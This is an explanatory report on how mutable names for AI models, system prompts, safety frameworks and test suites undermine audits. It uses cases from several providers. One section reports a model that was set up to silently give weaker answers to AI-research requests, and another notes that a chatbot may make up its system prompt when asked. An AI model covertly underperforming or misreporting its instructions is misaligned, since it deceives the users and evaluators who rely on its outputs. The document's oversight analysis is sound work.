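# Tying AI oversight commitments to fixed content instead of changeable names

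## Names, versions and the things they refer to

AI developers, auditors and lawmakers mostly refer to AI systems, and to the documents that govern them, by name. A model has a title and a number, a safety policy has a version, and a set of test questions has a web address. Most of these names are mutable, meaning the owner can change the content they refer to. An oversight commitment is a promise or duty about how a company builds, tests, supervises or releases an AI system. It usually depends on several such names, and its meaning shifts when the content behind any of them changes. Software engineers have the same problem with program files and have built tools that tie a reference to exact content. Researchers have begun to ask how far those tools can serve AI oversight.

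### An audit from March, read in June

In an invented example, an AI developer runs a chat service, and in March an outside auditor reports that Assistant 4, running Prompt 7, passed Suite 2 as Policy 3 requires. Assistant 4 is the model, and Prompt 7 is the developer's standing instructions to it. Suite 2 is a set of dangerous requests, written by a testing institute, that a safe assistant should refuse. Policy 3 is the developer's safety policy, which sets the share of those requests a model must refuse before release. The auditor counted 388 refusals out of 400, or 97 percent.

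By June all four names are the same and all four contents are different.

| Name | Content in March | Content in June |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant 4 | The model the auditor tested | A retrained model, after users complained that the old one refused ordinary chemistry homework |
| Prompt 7 | Forty lines of instructions | The same forty lines, plus one telling the model to trust users who say they are doctors |
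| Suite 2 | 400 requests | 420 requests: the institute dropped 30 ambiguous ones and added 50 harder ones |
| Policy 3 | Pass mark of 95 percent | Pass mark of 98 percent |

Someone who opens the report in June and looks up each name will find part of it false. The text now titled Policy 3 requires 98 percent, so the model, which scored 97 percent, did not pass "as Policy 3 requires". The auditor made no mistake but appears to have made one. If the developer had instead lowered the threshold to 90 percent, a model that failed in March with 93 percent would appear in June to have passed.

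The count is still true of the March test, in which that model with that prompt refused 388 of those 400 requests. But it is weak evidence about the June service, which runs a different model with different instructions.

Other parts of the report can no longer be checked. If the developer deleted the March model and the institute overwrote its file of questions, nobody can rerun the test to check the count of 388, or establish whether the auditor received the same model that the public was using in March. Suppose a second auditor runs Suite 2 in June and gets 91 percent. The retraining may have weakened the model, the new line in the prompt may have made it less strict, the harder questions may have lowered the score, or the first auditor may have miscounted. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, an essay from the research group TAIRC, says a tester in this position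 can report what a system did on a given date but should not blame an update for the difference without evidence that isolates the cause.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give a more exact account of what went wrong. They split a claim like the auditor's into two assertions. The first is that someone evaluated a system and found that it had a certain property. The second is that people who later use the same name will reach that system. In their notation, *r(i; c)* is the configuration that an identifier *i* leads to in circumstances *c*, which may be a date, a country or a group of users. The identifier is stable over a range of circumstances *C* if *r(i; c)* is the same for every *c* in *C*. A claim is "bound" if its identifier leads to a configuration and is stable over the whole range in which people mean to use the claim, and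 "unbound" otherwise.

The auditor's claim was bound for a reader in March but is unbound for a reader in June, because *r*(Assistant 4; March) and *r*(Assistant 4; June) are different models. The claim may still be correct about the model the auditor tested. The range *C* can be long in practice. Facchini (2026) points out in *Auditing a Moving Target* that New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year, while the model providers in the study promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model.

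Ristea and Mavroudis count an identifier as unstable only when the configurations differ "materially". This is a weakness in their definition, because somebody has to decide which differences are material. When a model runs on a company's own servers, the company usually decides, since nobody else sees the change.

### The artifacts, their issuers and the people who rely on them

Here, an artifact is a specific piece of digital content, such as a particular file or text. Five kinds matter most.

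Model weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model responds. Developers often keep the weights on their own servers, where customers send requests to a model name. Companies that build products on such a model, researchers who study it and auditors who test it all rely on weights that most of them have never had a copy of. Other developers publish their weights, and several hosting companies may then offer the same model under the same name, some in compressed form.

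A system prompt is the set of instructions that an operator places before the user's messages. The operator is whoever runs the product, such as the developer for its own chat service or a bank that has built a help desk on the developer's model. Users depend on these instructions, mostly without seeing them.

A model spec is a developer's published statement of how its models should behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. OpenAI writes its spec mainly for people, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Employees train and test models against it, and outsiders use it to tell whether an odd response is a mistake or intended. OpenAI usually aims to write the spec zero to three months ahead of what its models do. Some gap between the spec and a model's behavior is therefore normal, and anyone measuring it has to know which text and which model to compare.

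An evaluation suite consists of test tasks and the code, settings and scoring rules used to run them. Developers, universities, government institutes and commercial testers all write these suites, and auditors and regulators rely on the scores. A new scoring rule can change a score as much as a new model can. For example, OpenAI acknowledges that a small part of the apparent improvement in its chart of successive models' compliance with the Model Spec comes from measuring older models against more recent policies.

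A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's published policy on testing for severe risks and on the safeguards those risks require. Regulators and the public treat it as the company's commitment about when it will hold a model back. Companies also publish usage policies, which set rules for customers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that all their content policies covered the service as a whole rather than a particular model version. Knowing which model was running in March therefore doesn't establish which policy text was in force, and that has to be found out separately.

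### Four ways a reference can fail

The names in the auditor's sentence failed in different ways, which affects how easily the old content can be recovered.

Assistant 4 failed because its owner pointed the name at something else. Some model names, called aliases, are meant to be used this way. A provider can point an alias to successive models, while a snapshot is a name that the provider says stays with one model. Google offers "latest" aliases for its Gemini models and swaps the model behind them at every new release, with two weeks' notice by email. The old model may well remain available under another name after the switch, so a tester who recorded both the alias and the snapshot can often still find it.

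Somebody edited Policy 3, Prompt 7 and Suite 2 in place. OpenAI did the same with its Model Spec on August 18, 2026, and listed the changes in its *Model Release Notes*. The document's title and address stayed the same. OpenAI had explained in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would not write a blog post for every update, but planned to publish each version in a public repository, which lets readers recover older texts. Where an author keeps no such archive, the new text replaces the old. This is common on the web. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites earlier work by Jones and colleagues on scholarly references to web pages, in which more than 75 percent of the references led to content that had changed since the citation.

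A reference can also fail because the name leaves out part of the system. Suppose that in April the developer also replaced the filter that screens requests before they reach Assistant 4. The auditor's sentence doesn't mention the filter, which may have caused some of the 388 refusals. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed, but says it can change other parts of the system, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each word from the model's predictions. Such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior, so a provider can keep its promise about the name and still serve a system that behaves differently.

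Finally, the old content may disappear. *r(i; c)* then leads to nothing, or a name leads only to a successor. When Facchini returned to four models from an earlier audit after a year, the providers had retired two and a host had withdrawn a third.

A missing page or a retired model is the easiest of these failures to notice. *SemLink* (2026), a paper on automatic link checking, distinguishes dead links, which return an error, from working links to pages whose content has changed. Readers get a warning only when the link is dead. Similarly, a request to a retired model name usually fails, but a request to a name that now points to a different model returns a fluent answer.

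### Why a version number is still a name

The more specific names "Assistant 4.1.2" and "Policy 3.0" would have helped the auditor if the owner used version numbers carefully, but would not have guaranteed that the contents stayed the same. The third rule of Preston-Werner's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, the best-known convention for numbering software, forbids any change to the contents of a version after release; every modification needs a new number. But a software author adopts the convention by announcing it and then following the rules, and nothing stops an author from replacing the file behind 4.1.2 without changing the number. A developer may do this without being dishonest, because they think a correction is too small to need a new number or do not regard a new safety filter as part of the numbered product.

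The form of a name is also not enough to tell whether it always refers to the same model version. On Anthropic's own service, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two, and only someone who has read the documentation can tell which kind of name each one is. Google says only that models with stable names "usually don't change".

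Ristea and Mavroudis find the same mixture in older systems. Git, the program that most software projects use to record their history, lets people attach a tag such as "release 2" to a fixed point and later move or delete it. Digital object identifiers, the permanent numbers that publishers give to journal articles, stay reliable through social and contractual commitments. Git computes its commit identifiers from the content, so different content gets a different identifier. When a name isn't computed from content, readers must trust its owner to keep it attached to the same thing. Owners may have an excellent record of doing so, but for AI models this practice has little legal backing. Facchini read the terms of five model providers and one hosting company and found no clause guaranteeing that a specific model would stay the same.

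### Five separate questions

A person in June who wants to rely on the auditor's report has five things to find out.

- Is it the same content? The text now called Policy 3 either matches the one the auditor read or it does not.
- Who issued it, and when? A copy may match the auditor's word for word and turn out to be a draft that the developer never adopted.
- Does everyone see the same thing? The developer could send one Policy 3 to a regulator and post another on its website. With models this happens for ordinary commercial reasons. Ristea and Mavroudis mention staged rollouts, experiments on part of the user base, and settings specific to a country or an account, any of which can put different systems behind one name on the same day.
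- Is it what is running? A perfect record of the March weights is no proof that the servers are using them.
- Is it any good? Suite 2 may be too easy, and a pass mark of 95 percent may be far too low for requests about weapons. A fixed reference has no bearing on this, except that critics can be sure they are all criticizing the same thing.

People easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another, most often by treating a detailed safety report as evidence about the running service. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine companies in their sample gave their models dated or versioned names, and seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. They worked from public documents and ordinary customer access, and one person did the scoring, with a co-author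 checking the evidence afterwards. The lack of a way to check is not evidence that any company tested one model and served another.

### The case for mutable names

Mutable names are useful because people can read a name like "Assistant 4", remember it and use it in a contract or a conversation. The usual alternative is a digest, a string that a computer derives from the exact bytes of a file. A digest is typically 64 letters and digits that mean nothing to a reader.

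Changeable names also let publishers deliver fixes to the people who need them. Docker's *Building best practices* explains the tradeoff for images, the files that Docker's tools use to bundle a program with everything it needs. A publisher labels an image with a tag such as "alpine:3.21". When the publisher fixes a fault, it moves the tag to the fixed image, and everyone who rebuilds from that tag gets the fix. The disadvantage is that two builds from the same instructions can differ, and nobody has a record of which image went into which build. A customer can avoid this by pinning, which means recording the digest of one image and accepting no other. That customer gets the same image every time but, as Docker warns, opts out of automatic security fixes.

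The same holds for models. If the developer discovers in April that a certain phrasing makes Assistant 4 give weapons instructions, customers who use the alias can have the corrected model that night. Customers on the March snapshot stay exposed until each company switches to the new version. Policies need correction too, and OpenAI credits public feedback with many of the changes to its Model Spec. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* observes that an update can be an improvement overall and still invalidate a particular body of evidence. The improvement is often worth having anyway.

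In Docker, a developer can write a tag and a digest in the same reference. The tag identifies the image for human readers, and the digest determines which image the computer loads, even if the publisher has since moved the tag. When a newer digest appears, software can propose it for a person to approve, which leaves a record of every change. The auditor could likewise have put a digest after each of the four names in March. A reader in June could then compute the digest of the text posted as Policy 3, see that it differed from the auditor's, and know that the auditor had not necessarily applied the 98 percent mark. The reader could learn that the mark had been 95 percent only if somebody had kept a copy of the March text.

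## Models and system prompts that changed under the same name

A dated record of what each name had stood for would have helped anyone reading the March audit in June. OpenAI keeps such a record for its API, the interface other companies' programs use to send requests to its models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) covers only the changes OpenAI chose to announce, but it shows how often the system behind a model name can change in a year.

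### Aliases that moved

The alias chat-latest points to the model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI introduced it on May 5, 2026, announced a new release or an update on May 28, June 24 and August 6, and updated it again on October 7. Each version stayed current for three to nine weeks, after which scores measured on it no longer described the model behind the name. The definition of the alias also changed, from the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT in May to the latest model available to paying subscribers by October.

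OpenAI disclosed all of this, and every entry warned that the model would change regularly and recommended a different model for commercial products. But the entries give no dated name for the model behind chat-latest, so a tester who wanted to repeat a June experiment in August had no name to use to request the June model.

OpenAI was more helpful on January 13, when it moved five other aliases. It pointed one of them, sora-2, the name of a video generator, to a snapshot from December 2025 and told customers to use sora-2-2025-10-06 if they needed the previous one. A customer could send the same request to both snapshots and compare the results. But the name sora-2 doesn't show that it is an alias, so a customer who missed the notice had no reason to make the comparison.

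Even an alias with a version number can be moved to a different model. OpenAI released gpt-5.3-chat-latest on March 3 and pointed it to a newer model on March 16. By May 8, the company was telling customers that it would retire the name, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* (2026).

Customers can usually find out which model an alias points to today, but it is harder to find out which model it pointed to on an earlier date. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked when gpt-4o had begun to point to gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The reply listed aliases and their current snapshots but gave no start dates. An auditor who had recorded only "gpt-4o" would need those dates to know which model the audit had covered.

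Other providers move aliases similarly. Google pointed gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 2026, the day it released that model, according to a copy of Google's change list at Tech Dev Notes (2026). xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and now appears in its own documentation as SpaceXSI, gave a week's notice before moving grok-voice-latest to version 2.0 in August. In October it released version 3.0 and moved the alias the same day, according to SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026).

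A company can also edit its changelog after publishing it. In August, OpenAI's changelog entry for August 7 listed a model called daybreak-red-latest. By November, the same entry, still dated August 7, listed it as gpt-daybreak-red-latest. The change is trivial, but the entry has no note that it was edited.

### Changes behind a name that stayed put

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026. On March 13 it fixed a small bug in the image encoder, the component that converts a picture into a form the model can process. OpenAI announced that some image tasks might improve and that customers did not need to do anything. Most customers got an improvement, but anyone who had spent that first week measuring how accurately GPT-5.4 reads charts now had results for a system that no longer existed, and needed to account for the change.

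OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, and three days later it fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images. It recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations, which was better advice than it had given before. But because OpenAI gave the faulty version no separate name, only customers who had saved answers from the first three days could repeat the same requests and see what the fix had changed.

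In both cases OpenAI reported a change in what the model could do. On February 3 it instead reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex now ran about 40 percent faster because it had improved its inference stack, the software and hardware that run a model. "Model and model weights are unchanged," the entry added. An engineer can make a model faster in several ways, such as scheduling the same calculations more efficiently or rounding the weights to fewer digits, which slightly alters the answers. OpenAI's statement rules out rounding, and there is no reason to think it false, but customers could measure only the speedup and had no way to confirm that the weights were unchanged.

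A company can also change what a model produces, without renaming it, by changing a default setting. On August 28, SpaceXSI changed the default quality of its image generator, grok-imagine-image-2.0, from medium to "auto", which used low quality for generating images and medium for editing them. A program that sent the same image-generation request on August 27 and August 28 without specifying quality could therefore get a worse picture on the second day. Customers could avoid this by specifying the quality in each request, and they could spot the change on their bills because the company charges for the quality it delivers.

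### A dated name that led to another model

Requests for a retired snapshot usually fail, but xAI handled retirement differently in May 2026. Its naming guide, reproduced in Glama's *Migrating to New Models*, distinguished aliases from dated names such as grok-4-0709, which referred to a "specific model release".

On May 15, 2026, xAI retired grok-4-0709 and seven other models but kept their names working. *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* said that the old names would "continue to resolve" and that customers did not need to change their code. Requests for grok-4-0709 now went to Grok 4.3, set to low reasoning effort. Customers had about nine days' notice.

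The redirect kept products running, which many customers probably preferred to an outage, but it was worse for evidence than an outage would have been. A researcher who reran an old test of grok-4-0709 in June would have received normal answers, under the original dated name, from a different model with different settings. The most likely sign of the switch was the bill, because xAI charged Grok 4.3's prices for these requests. The company did somewhat better when it retired an image model in November, because responses in one of its two request formats included the replacement's name.

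### How far the promises go

Anthropic makes the strongest promise among the large providers. It commits to never changing the weights or configuration of an existing model ID and to releasing any new version under a new ID. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic also assured customers that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform that offered them, so a test run on Amazon's cloud would also be valid for Google's. The promise doesn't cover the serving system around the model, and Anthropic tells customers who notice odd behavior under a stable ID that an update to that system is the most likely cause.

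OpenAI advises customers to use dated snapshots. A 2025 copy of its API reference at Apidog recommends "pinned model versions" as the best way to get consistent behavior, and warns that the same prompt may work differently from one snapshot to the next. This advice helps customers choose a name but doesn't promise that everything behind that name will stay the same. Snapshots also expire. OpenAI has told customers that on December 10, 2026, it will shut down its GPT-5 snapshots dated 2025. A customer who quoted that notice in another forum thread, *Clarification needed*, could not tell whether the undated name gpt-5-mini would keep working after the snapshot it had pointed to was shut down.

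Google's model names have been hard to interpret even with the documentation. In 2025, Google's *Gemini models* explained that a name such as gemini-2.0-flash pointed to the latest stable version, while gemini-2.0-flash-001 was one specific version. But the same page listed gemini-2.5-pro, which has the same form as gemini-2.0-flash, as a specific stable model. Google reserved the right to replace experimental models without notice. On Google Cloud, the company's service for businesses, customers can now choose an "auto-updated alias," a clearer label for a name that always points to the latest stable model.

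Customers can check whether a provider has kept these promises only by running statistical tests on a model's answers.

### One name for two models

A name can also cover two different models on the same day. LMArena is a website that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked high there, but the variant on LMArena was not the model that Meta had released. Meta's announcement described the ranked variant as an experimental chat version, but people who saw only the name and the rank could easily assume the score belonged to the model they were about to download.

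Meta had published the weights of the released model, so outsiders could run it and compare its answers with those on LMArena. LMArena then ranked the released version too, and it placed far lower. When a provider keeps its weights private, outsiders can't run the model themselves to make this comparison.

### Grok's system prompt

Early on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, which answers users on the social network X. Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, documented the pattern the same day. On May 16, xAI said that the edit was unauthorized and that it had restored the earlier prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The company had given a similar explanation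 in February for a prompt edit that kept Grok from naming Elon Musk and Donald Trump as sources of disinformation.

For two days the public could see Grok's answers but not its system prompt. Some users asked Grok for the prompt and posted what it wrote, but this is weak evidence because a chatbot can make up a prompt. The answers were not a lasting record either, since X appears to have deleted many of them.

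xAI responded by promising to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share files along with the history of changes to them. It also promised stricter review of edits and round-the-clock monitoring. The Decoder pointed out that a published prompt would not explain everything. In tests in April, Grok had stopped repeating its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. Something else in the system may have been responsible. When someone called for openness about these other controls as well, the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied, "Good point."

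The new arrangement failed within two months. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, and in its retrospective xAI blamed a system prompt that included a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was missing from xAI's published prompt history. xAI was uploading its prompts by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went into use.

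Outsiders could discover the gap only because xAI had quoted the missing line. The repository's history recorded what xAI had uploaded, but readers had assumed that it also recorded what Grok had received.

A few days later, the repository worked as intended. Grok had been searching for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own, and it had found a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler" when they asked for its surname. xAI edited the prompts to stop both behaviors and published the edits, which Willison (2025) quoted line by line in *xAI*. Anyone could see which instructions were new and test whether Grok's answers had changed.

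Asking the model for its system prompt remained unreliable. Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused one user's request. This may have been a display fault, though it looked like a new policy of secrecy. Another user obtained a text, but Willison noted that Grok 4 Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt in a web search and repeated it.

### A published template with blanks in it

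The files in xAI's repository are templates. They contain variables, which are blanks that a program fills in before it sends the text to the model. The blanks are for parts of the system prompt that have to differ between conversations, such as the current date. The text that the model receives, with every blank filled, is the rendered prompt.

A variable in a prompt template can hold instructions as well as a date. Suppose a published template ends with a variable named "notice", which is normally empty. If an employee sets it to "Do not discuss the company's lawsuits", every user gets a chatbot with a new rule, but the file on GitHub doesn't change.

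The example is invented, and xAI may never have used a variable this way. Because it could have, identical templates in a prompt archive don't prove that the model received identical instructions. Comparing templates shows only whether their fixed wording changed.

### What other companies publish

Anthropic began publishing its system prompts before xAI did, and not in response to a scandal. It shared the system prompt of Claude 3 once, in March 2024. Since August of that year it has published the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps, and it promised to log changes to them. By mid-2025 the archive covered six models and included several updates, according to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Readers can look up which instructions Anthropic says it was using at a given time, which nobody could do for Grok before May 2025.

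Anthropic's archive had gaps as well. It did not cover the API, and it left out the descriptions of tools such as web search, which the model also receives as text.

Most companies in the same survey offered less. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published no system prompts for their leading models. Meta, DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Zhipu had published model weights, so anyone running a copy could write their own prompt, but none of the three disclosed the prompt used in its own chat service.

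The omission matters because companies use system prompts to correct safety problems. In June 2026 Anthropic found that its new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors did. It largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt on its website, according to its *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model. A company that uses the same model through the API writes its own system prompt, so it can't assume that safety results from the website apply to its service.

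### Claude Fable 5 and the invisible safeguards

The same system card contained a more contentious disclosure. Anthropic released the model in two forms with the same weights. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which had more safeguards, went on general sale on June 9, 2026. When Fable 5 detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or suspected distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), it passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user.

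For a fourth category, Anthropic had chosen another method. If a request concerned the development of frontier language models, such as the design of systems for training them, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. The system card stated that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduced the passage, which named three techniques:

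- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that engineers add to a model's internal calculations to push its behavior in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning usually trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone.

All of these can weaken an answer without changing the model's name or original weights, so a provider could use them and still keep a promise not to change the stored weights behind a name.

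Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. But an outside evaluator testing how well Fable 5 does AI research would send exactly the requests that the safeguards targeted. The safeguards could have weakened every answer in such a test, and the evaluator would have recorded a low score without knowing that Anthropic had caused it.

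Anthropic had disclosed the practice in its report. But the report ran to 319 pages, and the launch announcement listed the three visible safeguards and left out the fourth. Even a customer who had read the disclosure could not tell whether a particular answer was affected.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the restriction "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Some were angry that Anthropic would withhold help from AI researchers at all, a complaint that *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) separates from the objection to secrecy. Users had helped Anthropic improve earlier safeguards by reporting harmless requests that the filters had stopped, but they can't report mistakes that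 are hidden from them. The company could also widen an invisible safeguard later, and customers who noticed worse answers would not know whether the safeguard or the model was the cause.

Anthropic restricted this work because it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections, and its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. It explained the secrecy only afterwards, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand attackers' probing, while an invisible one can be narrower, which let it release the model sooner and with few false alarms.

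The technical argument has some merit. Many automated attacks try thousands of variations of a request and learn from each refusal, and a slightly worse answer gives them much less information. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that the argument applies equally to hacking, where Anthropic was willing to tell users about its safeguards.

Anthropic reversed the decision within two days of the launch and apologized, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Users would now see when a request in the fourth category went to Opus 4.8, and programs using the API would receive a reason for any refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms as a result. One person commenting on the essay had already had a false alarm after asking Fable 5 to check the mathematics in a research paper. Opus 4.8 answered well enough that this person would not have noticed the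 switch without the message.

The safeguards had therefore changed under the same name, Claude Fable 5, and the system card that described them had changed too. On June 11 Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card, which kept its title and its date of June 9. It also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards. On June 25 it corrected the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the report. Anthropic listed all these changes at the front of the document but did not reprint the replaced passage. Readers can still find the original wording because critics copied it in the first two days.

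## Safety policies, model specs and test suites that changed under the same title

Anthropic edited the Fable 5 system card within weeks of publishing it. Companies revise safety frameworks, model specs and evaluation suites over years, while other people keep citing them by title. A statement such as "this model complies with the company's safety policy" can then become true or false even though the model hasn't changed.

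### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to act and copy themselves without human help. No model yet needed ASL-4, so Anthropic promised to define it later.

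Anthropic (2023) worded its ASL-4 commitment in two ways. On one page it committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". On the next it wrote, "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". The second wording is more demanding because it sets the deadline before training and requires defining the tests.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article published the same day in the newsletter Obsolete, pointed out that Anthropic's policy at the time did not define ASL-4. Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before releasing an ASL-3 model, and had not done so.

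An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and cited an October 2024 revision that redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards instead of a class of models. The spokesperson also denied that the company could change the policy whenever it liked, since the board has to approve each change after consulting an outside trust. Anthropic later added that the current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model nearing that level, and that these were still missing.

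Anthropic had already dropped its promise to have the tests for one level ready by the time it built models at the level below. It wrote this on the last page of version 2.1, which took effect on March 31, 2025, before the release. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't naturally come in levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Few readers would have found that sentence. The spokesperson had cited the October 2024 revision, but its changelog entry doesn't mention the promise. On its policy web page, Anthropic (2026) describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and reports the new promise without saying that it replaced an old one. But the page linked to a redline, a copy of the policy with the changes marked, which discussed the dropped promise. Obsolete added this information to its article after publication.

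Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends partly on which text "the Responsible Scaling Policy" refers to. The 2023 text required ASL-4 evaluations before the company trained an ASL-3 model, but the March 2025 text did not. A reader commenting on a copy of Obsolete's article raised another possible defense, that Anthropic had applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution without determining that the model needed them.

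### Three degrees of disclosure

The owner of a document can change it without telling anyone, disclose the change where few people will look, or announce it. The title can stay the same in all three cases, but only an undisclosed change leaves outsiders with just the title to rely on. Anthropic's change to the ASL-4 promise was disclosed but hard to find.

A company can also change how it applies a policy without changing its text. Anthropic's 2023 policy described placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. Anthropic later used different tasks without updating the policy, so someone who read only the policy would have been wrong about which tasks were in use. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic acknowledged that the policy was ambiguous and could be read as requiring an update, and argued that the new tests were better.

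*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary on the October revision, rejected this explanation and accused the company of treating a firm threshold as an early warning. In the discussion, a reader compared the main text of the 2023 policy with its appendix, which defined the threshold by a broad type of task and listed five tasks only as samples. This reader concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy, though it might have chosen a poor test. The critic withdrew the accusation and apologized. The two could settle the point because Anthropic had kept the 2023 text online.

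### Announced revisions

An announcement may tell readers that a policy has changed without making every change easy to see. OpenAI released version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, and announced it in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025). *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that several safety experts praised the new version's clearer risk categories. But OpenAI would no longer test models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It would also consider releasing models it rated as high risk if it had adequate safeguards, whereas its previous limit was medium risk.

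Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. The original 2023 version had called for these tests. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, describes how OpenAI would fine-tune a model to bring out dangerous capabilities and then evaluate the result. Without this step, testers may underestimate what a model could do for someone who can retrain it.

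Adler wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. OpenAI had published the new text and a post about it, so his complaint was about how it handled one deletion. A deletion is hard to notice unless readers can compare the new document with the old one.

Version 2 appears to be the latest version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address new legal requirements, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities under our Preparedness Framework" in an upcoming model called Astra. That sentence gives no version number. "Critical" is one of the framework's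 risk levels, so if OpenAI redefines it, later readers could misunderstand what the company found in August.

Anthropic was more open about version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy than it had been about the ASL-4 promise. It announced the rewrite in a post on February 24 (Anthropic, 2026), and newspapers covered it. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that the company would no longer halt work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

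*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, reports that Anthropic removed language implying that it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead, and moved protection against theft by governments from its own commitments to its industry-wide recommendations. It did not weaken any safeguards already in place. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

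Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favorably, because they preferred honesty about constraints to promises the company would not keep. They also noted that a footnote in the old policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is harsher, accusing Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on, though it thanks the company for saying so in advance. Commentators disagreed about whether the change was justified, but they could tell that it had happened without searching a changelog.

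The policy's changelog is less informative about version 3.0 than about smaller revisions. Its entry for 3.0 calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation elsewhere. Anthropic's web page has redlines for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but not for 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would probably have been hard to use, which makes item-by-item comparisons like Williams and Freund's more valuable.

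By July 8, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, apparently the latest. The threshold for AI that automates AI research changed along the way:

- In version 3.0, a model crossed it by compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.
- In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in overall AI capabilities, which is different from a doubling of researchers' productivity.
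- In version 3.4, it decided that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

"Below the automated research threshold" can therefore mean different things in March and August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, which helps readers compare the two. The company has also started to archive old goals from its safety roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the former wording of each goal and the date the company set it.

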